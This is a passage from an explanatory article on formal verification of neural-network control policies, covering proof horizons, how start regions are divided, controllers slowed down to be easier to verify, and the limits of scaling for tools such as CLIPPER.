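A proof applies to the model, which may differ from the real system. Suppose the corridor robot can also drift by 0.1 metres per step in either direction. The right half of the start box then leads to positions between −0.6 and 1.1. These no longer fit inside the original box, so the proof for unlimited time fails. The proof works again if the start box is split into four. Cai and colleagues had to replace the camera with a neural network that generates images, and they acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

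A proof's horizon matters because a policy can be safe for the steps the proof covers and fail later. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) reports tests of a policy for a simulated quadrotor that avoided failure for 50 steps from 99.9% of sampled starts, but for 500 steps from only 84.5%.

The score depends on how the start states are divided into regions, even if the bounds are exact. Suppose a policy fails only from a strip that covers 0.05% of the start positions. If the strip falls inside one region, the score is 90% with 10 equal regions and 99.9% with 1,000. Two policies' scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same division.

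Like coverage, the score depends on how the start states are weighted. Equal weights suit MountainCar better than the camera-guided car, because MountainCar's simulator draws start positions uniformly, while many of the car's starting combinations of speed and distance may rarely occur on a road.

### Policies that are easier to analyse

A policy can also rank higher because its behaviour is easier to bound. Cai and colleagues slowed their braking controller from 20 decisions a second to 10 and then 5. This made the car slightly less safe in simulation, but the verifier had fewer steps to follow and accumulated less error.

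| Decisions per second | Cells with a simulated crash | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34.6% | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 57.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 60.4% | 3.5% |

Ranking the controllers by proved cells puts the slowest first, even though it crashes from the most cells. The fastest controller may be safe from anywhere between 26.7% and 65.4% of cells, and the slowest from between 60.4% and 63.8%. These ranges overlap, so the results do not show which is safer. A better verifier narrows the range without any change to the controller. CLIPPER later proved 1,116 of the fastest controller's undecided cells safe, partly by calculating how far the car could travel if the network never braked. This raised the controller's proved share from 26.7% to 37.9%.

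The mismatch is larger in Wu and colleagues' quadrotor results. The policy whose safety declined after 50 steps was proved safe for 50 steps from 58.9% of start regions. A policy trained with another method, CAP, was not proved safe from any region, but it stayed safe for 500 steps from 99.5% of sampled starts. Someone choosing by proved share would have picked the policy that failed far more often.

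There are still good reasons to prefer a policy that is easy to analyse. If a regulator or customer requires a proof of safety before a robot may operate, a safe policy that nobody can prove safe can't be used. A policy that is easy to analyse is also easier to check again after the robot is changed, and can be easier to repair. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that take a single action throughout each cell of the state space, and cite earlier work in which this kind of simplification reduced performance only slightly. When a proof fails, their method changes only the actions in selected cells.

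The argument for choosing the policy that is easier to prove safe is strongest when the proof covers every state the robot will start from. A partial proof is a weaker reason, because the robot will also start from unproved regions, where that policy may be worse. To compare policies, engineers need simulations from those regions as well as the share of start states proved safe.

Requiring a full proof can also greatly reduce reward. Wu and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for bounds that touch failure states, and obtained full proofs on all five of their tasks. On four of them, the reward was close to or above that of most other methods. But on a lane-following task it was 214, compared with 383 for a RESPO policy proven safe from 99.8% of start regions. Whether proving the last 0.2% is worth the lost reward depends on how often the car starts in those regions and how bad a failure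 would be.

### How far the proofs scale

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call scalability "the dominant bottleneck" for proofs over many steps, and note that there are no standardized benchmarks for comparing such methods on reinforcement learning policies. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write that methods that propagate sets of states need highly accurate, deterministic models and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems.

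Akinwande and colleagues' tests of CLIPPER suggest the current limits. They used 12 control problems with 2 to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 steps and networks of 50 to 512 hidden neurons. In four problems, sampled runs indicated that the property to be proved was false. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight, and none of the five rival tools proved it in either of the remaining two. Those two were a quadrotor with 12 state variables and only 192 hidden neurons, and a docking spacecraft with 4 state variables and 512 hidden neurons.

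Larger networks can be verified when the state is simple. Cai and colleagues also verified a braking system with 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, the kind used in transformers. They proved 57.1% of cells safe, but the analysis took about 3,600 GPU-hours for a system with just two state variables, and they warn that the time could grow exponentially with more variables. Training a policy to be provable helps only to a limited extent. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, Wu and colleagues obtained a full proof for 15 steps, although the same policy never failed in simulated runs of 500 steps.
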